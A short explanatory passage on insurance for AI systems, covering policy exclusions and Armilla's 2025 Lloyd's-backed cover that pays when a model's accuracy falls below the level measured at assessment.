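An insurance exclusion may do more than a lawsuit to make a buyer look closely at a vendor, because the buyer learns of the exclusion when renewing the policy, before anything has gone wrong. But if the buyer is small, the exclusion also leaves less money for people harmed by the model to claim.

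Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pay when a model performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. For example, a policy could pay if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. Because the insurer's own money is at stake, it needs to test the model before setting a price. Such a policy would cover a decline in the dispute assistant's accuracy, but if the insurer's first test measured only average accuracy, it would not cover a fault present from the start, such as rejecting too many valid claims from customers who write imperfect English.
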